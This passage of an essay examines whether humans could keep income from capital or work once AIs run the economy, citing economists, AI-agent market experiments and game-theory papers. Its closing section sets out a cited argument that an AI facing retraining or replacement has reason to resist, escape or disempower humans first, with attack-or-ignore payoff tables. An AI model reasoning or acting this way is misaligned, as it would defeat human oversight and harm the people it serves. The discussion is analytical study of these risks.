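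Patel's taxpayers also stay put because moving is hard, but AI-run industry could move easily. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal capital. One raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country takes about a decade to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, it takes a year at most. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters and space. Countries that wanted to tax AIs to benefit humans would therefore have to agree on a rate, and any country that stayed out of the agreement might soon outgrow the rest.

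A real retirement also ends in death, so the nurse can run down her savings, but humanity would have to live on its savings indefinitely. Trammell and Patel argue that once nobody can earn a wage, an heir who squanders a family fortune can't rebuild it, and neither can her descendants. They suggest that the state might even need to limit how fast people spend.

### Richer every year, and able to buy less

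Suppose that the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and that assets return 30 per cent. Each year humans lose 5 per cent of their wealth to spending and taxes, while AIs save enough to keep the total growing. Human wealth is then multiplied every year by

1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235,

so it grows by 23.5 per cent. The human share of all wealth is multiplied by 0.95, and it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. After 45 years humans are about 13,000 times as rich as they were, and their share is a tenth of what it was.

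How much humans can buy depends on the good. If factories can make any quantity of it at a steady price, humans can buy 13,000 times as much after 45 years. If the supply is fixed and the price rises with the economy, as it might for land or energy, the amount they can buy shrinks by 5 per cent a year, to a tenth after 45 years. Humans can buy more of a good each year only if its price rises by less than 23.5 per cent a year.

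| Yearly rise in the price of a good | What human wealth buys after 10 years, compared with today | After 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3 times as much | 13,300 times as much |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 183 times |
| 20% | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 23.5% | the same | the same |
| 30% | 0.60 times | 0.10 times |

Whether humans could live off investments depends on the price of resources in fixed supply. People need food, which takes land, water and energy to produce, and cheap televisions would not make up for being unable to afford it.

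Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent, and see few signs of it rising. But rents can rise quickly even if the share doesn't. If the rent on all land is always 5 per cent of income, and income grows by 30 per cent a year, then total rent also grows by 30 per cent. Since the amount of land stays the same, the rent on each acre rises by 30 per cent too, as in the bottom row of the table. Rents would rise more slowly only if the share fell or the supply grew, for example because AIs moved their industry into space. Trammell and Patel presume that the share will eventually rise to 100 per cent, as solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though they think this may be a long way off. That would make land 20 times more expensive, on top of the increase from economic growth.

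The same figures give a rough idea of how much income humans would need. Crops now cover about 12 per cent of the world's land. Renting that much average land would cost about 0.6 per cent of world income if landowners received 5 per cent of world income, and 12 per cent if they received all of it. If humans started with half of world income and their share shrank by 5 per cent a year, it would fall below 12 per cent after about 28 years and below 0.6 per cent after about 86. Better greenhouses would let humans feed themselves for longer, perhaps much longer, but AIs would be bidding for the electricity needed to run them.

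In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson discusses a mild form of the problem, in which other people's richer descendants might outbid yours for scarce and widely wanted things, such as property with a sea view. He notes that this matters less if the others prefer mountains. He argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive, because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence. That works if the savings grow faster than the price of what the descendants need. Although AIs would have no interest in sea views as such, they would want energy and places to put machines.

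*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* illustrates the danger with a parable about monkeys who own index funds, which hold shares in every large company. The monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city where humans do all the business. The government and various companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

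Optimistic estimates often leave out this step. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that after American billionaires' wealth doubles 16 times, 1 per cent of it could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At 30 per cent growth, 16 doublings take about 42 years. But the essay measures this wealth by its power to buy what humans need, and by that measure the wealth in the bottom row of the table never doubles.

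Humans could protect themselves by owning fixed resources, such as land, directly. Someone who owns the land that feeds her doesn't have to rent it, and she gets richer when its price rises. Starting now would be cheap. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house, about $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most people own the house instead, and much of its value is in a building that wears out. The land would feed its owner as long as she could pay the tax on it and resist selling.

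### Who would own the new machines?

The example assumed that humans earn the same return as everybody else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that they would not. He cites the landowning aristocracy as a precedent. It entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force or irrelevant.

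Part of his explanation is that the new wealth took forms the aristocrats didn't own, such as factories and railways. Buying an index fund may not protect today's investors from the same problem, because the fund buys companies already on the stock market, while much of the growth in a technological revolution happens in new ones. Many of these grow out of their own profits and hardly need investors. Landlords also charged factory owners too little because they didn't know how much a site was worth to them, and the factory owners saved the difference. Millidge expects AIs to build up their own capital in the same way. Even where humans still owned a business on paper, AI managers would know far more about it and would control it in practice.

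Figures in Trammell and Patel support the point about indexing. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now, and most people can't buy shares in them. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. So even if humanity as a whole could live on dividends, billions of people would depend on the generosity of other humans.

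Millidge says that if even 1 per cent of the value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share must shrink towards zero. He is right, but this could take years or centuries, depending on how much goes to newcomers. Suppose the economy grows by 30 per cent a year and humans keep a fraction *c* of the growth on their holdings, while AIs get the rest. Ignoring spending and taxes, the human share is multiplied each year by (1 + 0.3*c*)/1.3. It halves in 300 years if humans keep 99 per cent of the growth, in 30 years if they keep 90 per cent, and in less than six years if they keep half. Millidge suspects that established owners in past revolutions kept less than half.

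There is a good case that humans could live off their investments. Astral Codex Ten describes the argument that everybody will have about equally good AI investment advisers and earn about the same return, so shares of wealth will stay roughly fixed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that loyal AIs would remove the information problem, and that aristocrats with half of the capital would probably have stayed on top if half of the industrialists and half of the workers had also been devoted to enriching them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the humans who own the capital. If AIs do earn wages, cheap computing may push those wages down to subsistence, and if it doesn't, humans can tax them at more than 50 per cent.

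These writers disagree mainly about whether AIs keep what they earn. Trammell and Patel treat an AI entrepreneur as capital that a person owns and leaves to their children, while Millidge treats it as an agent with its own savings. Each is probably right about the kind of AI they describe.

This creates a problem for anyone who hopes that AIs will defend human property because they also own property. An AI that can save has a reason to defend property rights, but its savings shrink the human share of wealth over time. An AI that earns only subsistence wages doesn't shrink the human share in this way, but it has no property to protect.

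Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set out a model in which both things happen. Output depends on machines, *K*, and on cognitive work, which either humans, *H*, or AI can do:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)).

Machines and cognitive work complement each other, so whichever is scarcer earns more. Once AI can do every essential task, it can run on whatever hardware exists, and cognitive work stops being scarce. The share of income that goes to machines, including chips and robots, then tends towards 1, while the shares that go to human work and AI software tend towards 0. Retirees who own machines, such as those in a data centre, would benefit. But in a version called a dual economy, AIs keep their own earnings while respecting human property. Both humans and AIs accumulate machines, but AIs do it so much faster that the human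 economy becomes a vanishingly small share of the total.

The model leaves out land and energy, so it can't show whether humans in the small economy could still afford food. Growiec and colleagues add that two economies on a finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that AIs might then disregard human property. Their policy analysis assumes that humans avoid this. They think the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are a basic income that rises with income from capital and is funded by taxes on capital, and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the capital stock that they can't sell. A fixed payment wouldn't work for long. If prices rose by 30 per cent a year, it would lose half its value in less than three years.

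### Losing everything lawfully

A land tax is the simplest lawful way to lose property. Suppose the woman with the solar field earns 20 a year from it, but the land would earn 100 as a data centre site. If the tax is 80 per cent of what the land could earn in its best use, she owes 80 a year and has to sell. She won't get much for the land because the buyer will owe the same tax, and afterwards she has to rent somewhere to live.

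Economists have long recommended taxing land, usually because, as Trammell and Patel explain, a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land and landlords can't move it abroad. AIs could adopt this tax for the same reasons, without intending to hurt an owner who has no wage. Under the tax, she could keep only land that she uses about as profitably as an AI would.

Shares can be diluted. If a woman owns ten of a company's 100 shares and its AI managers issue themselves another 900 as pay, she is left with 1 per cent of a company that is worth no more than before. If the new shares were instead sold to outsiders at a fair price, she would lose influence but no money. In 2005 Facebook issued new shares that cut the stake of Eduardo Saverin, one of its founders, to less than a tenth of the company. He sued, settled and still became a billionaire. So dilution needn't ruin shareholders if the company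 grows enough and a court will hear their complaints. But shareholders who can't follow what the managers are doing may not know they have grounds to sue.

She might also sign her property away. One commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that Millidge was too optimistic, because humans are open to persuasion and sometimes take bad deals, so AIs that are good at dealing with people will get more out of us than today's economy suggests. Even if each family had only a 1 per cent chance a year of signing something ruinous, half would be ruined within 69 years, and without wages they would have no way to recover.

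Something like this happened to Native Americans. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the US government divide tribal land into individual plots and hold them in trust, usually for 25 years. After that, the owners could sell or mortgage their plots and had to pay tax on them, and many lost their land. The government also sold land it called surplus. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

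The law can change. Between 1604 and 1914, the English and later British parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned about a fifth of England from shared fields and commons into private land. People with legal title usually received a plot, but cottagers who had grazed a cow on the common by custom often got nothing, because the landowners who dominated parliament didn't count custom as ownership. AIs could similarly respect every property deed but decide that nobody had ever owned clean air, river water or a tolerable temperature.

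The best defence against these losses is probably to own assets that one can't sell, through a family trust or the kind of universal capital that Growiec and colleagues describe. That would prevent losses from bad contracts and most persuasion, but would do little against taxes or legislation. A good, loyal AI adviser would help with all of these, but that again requires at least some AIs that care about what happens to their humans.

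### What happened to rentiers?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, accepts much of Millidge's history but is far less troubled by it. He argues that the aristocrats lost their dominance as a class, but most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Many of them invested in industry and did well, and even those who didn't could often live as well as before or better. Millidge partly agrees. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than to have been a powerful lord several hundred years ago, and that almost all humans might live in great abundance while their share of wealth shrank towards zero. He and Barnett differ mostly over whether the loss of power is bad.

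It is less clear how typical the comfortable aristocrats were. In the comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader says that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, and another replies that we notice only the royals who stayed rich. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles, about 2 per cent of its people. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for what happened to the ordinary ones.

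Britain is the favourable case, since it had no revolution in this period. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and farm rents fell. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent, which had risen to 80 per cent by 1949. Owners demolished well over a thousand country houses in the twentieth century. But landowners did well if economic growth increased demand for their particular land. The Grosvenor family, whose fields had become Mayfair and Belgravia, remains among the richest in the country.

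The comparison is weakest on food. British landlords lost rent because farmland had in effect become more plentiful, which made bread cheaper for everyone, including them. If humans lived among AIs, land might instead become scarcer and bread more expensive. Industrialists also ate bread, so they had good reason to expand its supply, whereas AIs would grow food only if humans could pay for it.

Elsewhere rentiers did worse. Before 1914, many middle-class French families lived on government bonds. When France returned to gold in 1928, it fixed the franc at a fifth of its pre-war value, and the bonds had lost most of their purchasing power. In Germany, the inflation of 1923 made savings in marks worthless. A law of 1925 gave mortgage lenders back about a quarter of their money and most holders of government bonds much less, while people who owned factories or farmland had generally kept them.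 The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's foreign debts in 1918, ruining many French savers. Russia settled with France in 1996 for $400 million, a small fraction of what it had owed. Rentiers therefore did worst when they owned promises of money, and pensions are also promises of this kind.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Thomas Piketty on the Politics of Equality*, the economist Thomas Piketty argues that the growing equality of the last two centuries came from movements to end aristocratic and colonial societies, not from inevitable economic forces. If he is right, Millidge's economic explanation is incomplete, because rentiers lost much of their wealth when other people gained control of the law. AIs might also gain control of the law, and humans living off investments could then lose their wealth in the same way.

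In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give Qatar as a present-day example of a country whose citizens live very well on the work of others. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, and citizens can retire at 50 on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. They also note that rich democracies spend 15 to 35 per cent of national income on social programmes, up from single digits a century ago, even though the rich would prefer to spend less.

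But Qatari citizens run the police, the army and the courts, and can send migrant workers home. The pensioners and poor families who receive social spending in democracies can vote, and have relatives who vote. These examples show that a state will support people who don't work if those people control it or have political influence, but humans might lose both.

The Osage Nation in Oklahoma had wealth like Qatar's but no state of its own to protect it. In the early 1920s, oil royalties made its members some of the richest people per head in the world. A 1906 law had given each of 2,229 people an equal share of the income, and they generally could not sell their shares. Courts appointed white guardians to manage the money of many Osage, and many of the guardians stole it. To inherit shares, some white men married into Osage families and had their new relatives murdered. At least two dozen Osage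 were killed. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting the shares. The Nation still owns its oil, and the shares still pay. Its property survived because the law prevented anyone from buying it, but for years the same legal system did little to protect the owners.

Most people who lost the property they lived off still survived, usually by finding work. The cottagers who lost their commons became farm labourers or went to work in the mills, and German savers went back to earning wages when the currency recovered. A human who lost her investments in an economy run by AIs would also need a job, but the AIs might have no reason to hire her.

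## Would humans have anything to sell?

The cellist in Lisbon may lose her savings, but she could still try to earn money by playing. The AIs around her are better than she is at everything, including the cello. One of them might still hire her because she has a comparative advantage in music, though the pay might not be enough to live on.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Suppose again that an AI can make 100 circuit boards or 20 songs in an hour, while the cellist can make one board or one song. Each works for ten hours. The AI wants 40 songs, so without trade it spends two hours on songs and eight on boards. The cellist divides her time equally between the two.

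If they trade, she makes only songs and sells five of them to the AI for three boards each. The AI then has 35 songs left to make, which takes an hour and three-quarters, and it spends the rest of its time on boards.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cellist | 5 songs, 5 boards | 5 songs, 15 boards |
| AI | 40 songs, 800 boards | 40 songs, 810 boards |

Each gains ten boards. The five extra songs took her as long as five boards would have and saved the AI enough time to make 25, and the two split the difference of 20 equally.

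Any price between one and five boards would leave both better off. Above five, the AI would make the song itself. So the most she can earn is five boards an hour, a twentieth of what the AI makes in that time. The five-board limit doesn't fall if AIs get faster at everything, since an AI that could make 200 boards or 40 songs an hour would still give up five boards to make a song. But if the AI improved only at music, to 100 songs an hour, it would pay her at most one board, which she could make herself.

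Trade therefore leaves her at least as well off as she would be working alone. That guarantee helps someone with a farm, who can grow her own food. But someone without land would starve working alone, so a wage can leave her better off and still not pay for enough food. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

### What could she charge?

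In money, the limit on her wage is

wage ≤ *r*/*k*,

where *r* is the price of an hour of AI time and *k* is the number of hours she needs to match one AI-hour at the task where she compares best. For the cellist, *k* is 20. If she needs $3 a day, which is the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, and works eight hours, she has to earn 37.5 cents an hour.

| Price of an AI-hour | Highest wage if *k* = 2 | If *k* = 20 | If *k* = 1,000 |
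|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $2 |
| $20 | $10 | $1 | 2 cents |
| 20 cents | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.02 cents |

The cellist could live on any wage in the top row but on none in the bottom row. For comparison, renting a leading AI chip cost roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. If an hour of the AI's time cost $2, she could charge at most 10 cents an hour.

These limits assume that hiring her takes none of the AI's time. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points out that an AI might finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. If an AI makes 20 songs an hour, or one every three minutes, but needs four minutes to tell the cellist what it wants and check the result, she won't get the job even if she plays for nothing. Newman adds that AIs will often do better work too, and few patients would accept a higher risk of death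 to save money on a human surgeon.

### Will AI time stay expensive?

The best-known case for optimism is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith expects computing power to remain scarce and to be worth more in other uses than in most human jobs, leaving those jobs to people. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering instead. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times better with patients, but each appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient. Smith adds that if average income reached $10 million, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

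The example depends heavily on the computing power costing $2,000. Suppose that manufacturers build more chips until the same computing power costs $500. A patient who sees the AI then pays $500 for $1,000 of value, a gain of $500. The human doctor can offer him a gain of only $200, even if she charges nothing. On these figures, she keeps her patients only while the computing power costs more than $800.

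Smith rejects this objection. He thinks no amount of computing power could make his argument fail, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's time keeps rising. But the total value of something can rise while the value of one more unit falls. People would pay almost anything for their first litre of water each day and almost nothing for their thousandth. If anyone can build more chips, people will keep building them until another hour of AI time earns only what it costs to supply.

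The answer therefore depends on how much chips will cost. Smith cites Rock's law, according to which the price of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence that computing will stay expensive, because each new factory produces far more computing power than the last, and the price of a given amount of computing has fallen for decades. He also mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

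Smith argues only that well-paid jobs for everyone are possible, not certain, which is less than his critics often suppose. He stressed this in a new introduction when he reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, and he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. But in a world of many powerful AIs, the AIs that wanted the energy would also have most of the say over any law that rationed it. Smith also assumes throughout that humans own the AIs, and he lists the chance that AIs will demand ownership of their own means of production as a worry.

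### The cost of keeping a cellist

Humans need land and energy, and AIs could use both. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. At typical American rents of around $160 an acre, that much land costs about $80 a year. Solar developers commonly offer several times as much per acre where they can connect to the grid. Solar farms now use so little land that this hardly affects the price of food. If AIs wanted to cover most of the Earth in solar panels, farmers would have to match their bids.

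Energy use allows a more direct comparison between human and AI labor. A human body runs on about 100 watts. A cellist who works eight hours a day has to stay alive for all 24, so her body uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour she works. If an AI runs on one kilowatt and does the work of 20 cellists, it uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours to replace an hour of her work. She would need six times as much energy as the AI, even if her body could run directly on electricity.

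She can't, so the real gap is far larger. Solar panels supply about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so panels on her fifth of a hectare would supply 20 kilowatts. That comes to 60 kilowatt-hours for each hour she works, or 1,200 times what the AI needs. AIs might invent much better ways of making food, but these would have to close almost all of this gap before she could support herself.

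The price of electricity doesn't affect the comparison, because it would be the same for her and the AI. If only energy limited the number of AIs, a richer economy wouldn't save her job. Her wage and her food bill would both rise with the cost of energy. Smith accepts this, and writes that it could then make economic sense to starve people to run more AIs. He compares this to the cash crops that may have worsened an Indian famine in the late nineteenth century. He hopes chips will remain so hard to make that they limit the number of AIs before energy does.

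### Horses and engines

Eliezer Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he gives an example in which one country is better than another at making both hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the first country one hour of work out of 26 and the second five hours out of 50. He objects that this calculation assumes everybody's labour will go on existing. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if it were worth that much to him and he couldn't get one for less from anybody else.

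Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their number in the United States still fell from around 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. Around 1915, feed for horses and mules took up about a quarter of American cropland. Smith thinks food was less of a problem than city stables and the human time needed to look after horses, since calories were getting cheaper. Either way, people found better uses for the resources horses needed.

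Some of Yudkowsky's readers object that horses never traded with anyone. Their owners decided what work they did and whether they bred, whereas the theory of comparative advantage is about parties who can refuse a deal. That is true, but freedom would have helped the horses only if they also had pasture. A free horse with no land would have had to earn its oats by pulling carts, in competition with lorries.

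Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives a better reason to doubt the comparison. He argues that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, which made the two almost perfect substitutes. The relative abilities of AIs and humans vary much more from task to task. Computers easily multiply ten-digit numbers but have long been bad at moving around a room. Even people with and without university degrees are far from perfect substitutes. Economists estimate that if the relative wage of one group falls by 1 per cent, employers hire nearly 2 per cent more of that group relative to the other. If the two groups were perfect substitutes, employers would hire only the cheaper one, however small the difference in cost.

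This helps humans, but it doesn't put a floor under their wages. Tabarrok jokingly imagines an AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. Human economists could then charge half the price of an AI-hour, or 10 cents an hour if an AI-hour cost 20 cents. The estimate for graduates also comes from comparing humans with other humans, who all have to eat and can't be copied by an employer.

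Tabarrok also argues that humans can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. This holds only as long as the tractor needs a driver. He further argues that humans will own the AIs and spend much of the proceeds on things that other humans make, but this depends on income from property, which humans might lose. He concedes that things could go badly if AIs stopped getting smarter while robots improved a great deal, because robots with roughly human minds would replace people without making the economy much richer.

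The American horse population has partly recovered, to about 6.65 million, mainly because people enjoy riding. Some AIs may similarly want music because a human made it. Supporting eight billion people at $3 a day would cost nearly $9 trillion a year, or about 8 per cent of world income. If the economy grew a thousandfold and subsistence cost stayed the same, it would be enough for AIs to spend less than 0.01 per cent of world income on human work. If the cost of land and energy kept pace with the economy, they would still have to spend 8 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a preference for things made by humans.

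### Furs and farmland

Yudkowsky's other example is the European settlement of North America. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but Native American labour was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land.

The history of the fur trade fits this well. From 1670, the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Cree and other trappers across what is now northern and western Canada. The trappers knew the country and worked for less than it would have cost to send Europeans. For two centuries the company brought in few settlers, because they would have disturbed the animals. Then Canada acquired the territory in 1870 and wanted the prairies for wheat. The trappers were still as good at trapping, but within about 15 years the buffalo had nearly disappeared, many people had starved, and most of the Plains nations were living on small reserves.

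Trade can therefore protect people for a long time if their customers want something they are well placed to supply from the land as it is, but it does little to protect them once someone has a more profitable use for the land.

### Would anyone hire an ant?

The researcher Katja Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful jobs, and that humans don't hire them because the two can't communicate. She was responding to the common remark that AIs will have no use for human workers, just as humans don't trade with ants. By her estimate, a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day, a colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while an American cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and a cafeteria's crumbs probably weigh less than that. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so Grace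 thinks they could hire humans for whatever humans still do well.

This is a good point about ants, but a robot vacuum cleaner that costs $300 and lasts three years works for about 27 cents a day. The colony can't match that when its food alone costs $3 a day. Ants that could talk might still find work in cafeterias without a robot, and perhaps inside narrow pipes until somebody built a small enough machine. Several readers answered Grace with the same argument about humans, that a machine could do anything a human does with fewer resources.

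Communication doesn't always lead to trade, either. Dogs understand much of what people want, but people own them and decide what they get. Beekeepers take honey and leave cheap syrup in its place. An AI that could take what it wanted from humans might do the same.

Grace also notes that ants could be paid to go away. A homeowner might put out a plate of honey in the garden if the ants would agree to stay out of the kitchen. An AI that wanted a site for a data centre might likewise find it cheaper to pay the humans there to leave than to fight them. But it wouldn't pay more than it would cost to remove them by other means, and the cellist would still need food after she had spent the money. The AI would also need to trust her neighbours, because the deal might not be worth making if one human in a hundred broke it and smashed the machines.

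### An economy in which the strong never buy from the weak

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach an even bleaker result with a mathematical model. Their economy has a fixed amount of money. Each agent, human or AI, sells one product and spends fixed shares of its money on its own product and on each of the others. Each buyer gets a fixed amount of utility per dollar from each seller. As money circulates, each agent's holdings settle at a long-run average, and each agent chooses its spending shares to maximize its utility per round at that average.

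With two agents, suppose that A spends a share *p* of its money on B's product, and B spends a share *q* on A's. A ends up holding *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If a dollar brings A *a* units of utility when spent on its own product and *b* units when spent on B's, A gets

*q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]/(*p* + *q*)

per round. Say that B spends everything on A, so *q* is 1. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets *a*. If it spends everything on B, it holds half the money and gets *b*/2. So A should buy only if B's product is at least twice as good for the money as its own. Cai and colleagues prove that unless this is true for both agents, they don't trade at all.

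An agent can thus gain by buying from its own customers. In one of their examples with three agents, the first agent does best to buy from a seller that offers one unit of utility per dollar and ignore one that offers 9.8. The seller it buys from spends half of its money on the first agent's product, while the other spends only 1 per cent.

The main result is for a model with two powerful AIs and two weaker agents who represent humans. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI therefore never buys from a human, because it could spend the same dollar on its own product, get more for it and keep the money. If humans kept buying from AIs, they would run out of money, because none of it would come back. So the humans trade only with each other, and the AIs bring them no economic benefit.

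The model rules out comparative advantage from the start, so this result doesn't refute it. The cellist got work by charging less than it would have cost the AI to make a song, but humans in the model can't cut their prices, because what each seller offers for a dollar is fixed. Comparative advantage also requires more than one type of product, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. The result is more relevant when the price that would get a human hired is too low to live on, because then she can't offer AIs a better deal than they offer themselves.

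The humans in the model can live without trading with AIs. A baker, a doctor and a cellist can support themselves by working for one another, however good AIs are at baking, medicine and music. But the model contains no land or energy, and a real baker needs flour and electricity. If humans had to buy these from AIs, their money would drain away as Cai and colleagues describe, unless they sold something to AIs or had income from property.

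### How do AI agents treat people in markets?

AIs already help people choose what to buy, and researchers have begun to test whether they judge human sellers' offers fairly. For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, also chose.

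| Item | AIs choosing GPT-4's text | Humans choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

There were only 13 human judges, and the models are now old. Laurito and colleagues worry that people may have to pay for AI writing help to get a fair chance, and that AI agents might gradually push humans out of the economy. The first worry seems better supported, because the models were reacting to the wording and had no information about the seller. A human could therefore avoid the penalty by having an AI write her advertisement.

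In a multipolar order, it would matter whether each AI favours its own kind or AIs in general. Dmitrij Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiment and found no detectable sign that models preferred their own writing to that of other models. The estimated difference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and a difference of 3.4 points or more would probably have been detected. A study of job applications, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), found that models did prefer CVs they had written to those by humans or other models, with a self-preference of 68 to 88 per cent. Human-written text did badly in both studies.

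Speed may be a bigger problem for human sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. A customer's agent might have to find the cheapest restaurant that served certain dishes and had live music. Given the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models tended to take the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A human who answered messages by hand would rarely be the first to reply. The models also did worse with longer lists of options. With 100 search results instead of three, customers whose agent was Claude Sonnet 4 were 65 per cent worse off.

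Markets run by AI agents may also leave many sellers without customers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers know more than their customers, as dentists and mechanics do. Nearly all the AI agents took part, compared with about 50 to 60 per cent of sellers in an earlier experiment with people. But customers in the AI markets bought from fewer sellers. Some AI sellers meant to prioritise efficiency kept trading at a loss, which a self-interested AI would have no reason to do.

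The most lifelike experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel versions of the market, some employees had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Employees with the weaker model didn't notice the disadvantage, and rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for the others, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair.

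A skilled bargainer would probably have this advantage whatever it wanted, so the finding may well apply to AIs that act for themselves. The finding suggests that the cellist would get close to one board for her song rather than five, and might think she had done well. The preference for quick replies is less likely to last, because it costs the buyer money, and an AI spending its own money would have good reason to get rid of it.

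Humans also can't count on the generosity that today's AIs show in experiments. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies comparing language models with people in economic games. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for humans. But companies train these models to be helpful, and GPT-3.5 had nothing of its own to lose.

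One agent in Anthropic's market did shop for itself, but the idea and the money came from an employee named Mikaela, who had said it could buy itself one present for under $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the human who owned them brought them to the office.

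## If AIs could rob humans, when would they hold back?

The agent that paid $3 for the ping-pong balls had no way to steal them. A more capable AI might be able to take what humans own instead of buying it. Two papers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when such an AI would hold back.

### Why each side attacks

*AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from current law, under which a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company will want to replace it. Once replaced, the AI would achieve almost none of its goals, which gives it a reason to resist or escape. Police and courts would side with the company, and a capable AI could foresee this. Its best chance might be to disempower humans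 before they noticed.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein put made-up numbers on this prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Each cell gives the humans' payoff, then the AIs'.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by holding back. The same is true for the AIs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would each get if neither attacked.

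The result depends on a lone attacker getting 5,000. If war destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful neighbour. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. If the AI wouldn't gain from confrontation, peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, meaning neither side would gain by changing course alone. If the AI would gain, conflict is the only equilibrium.

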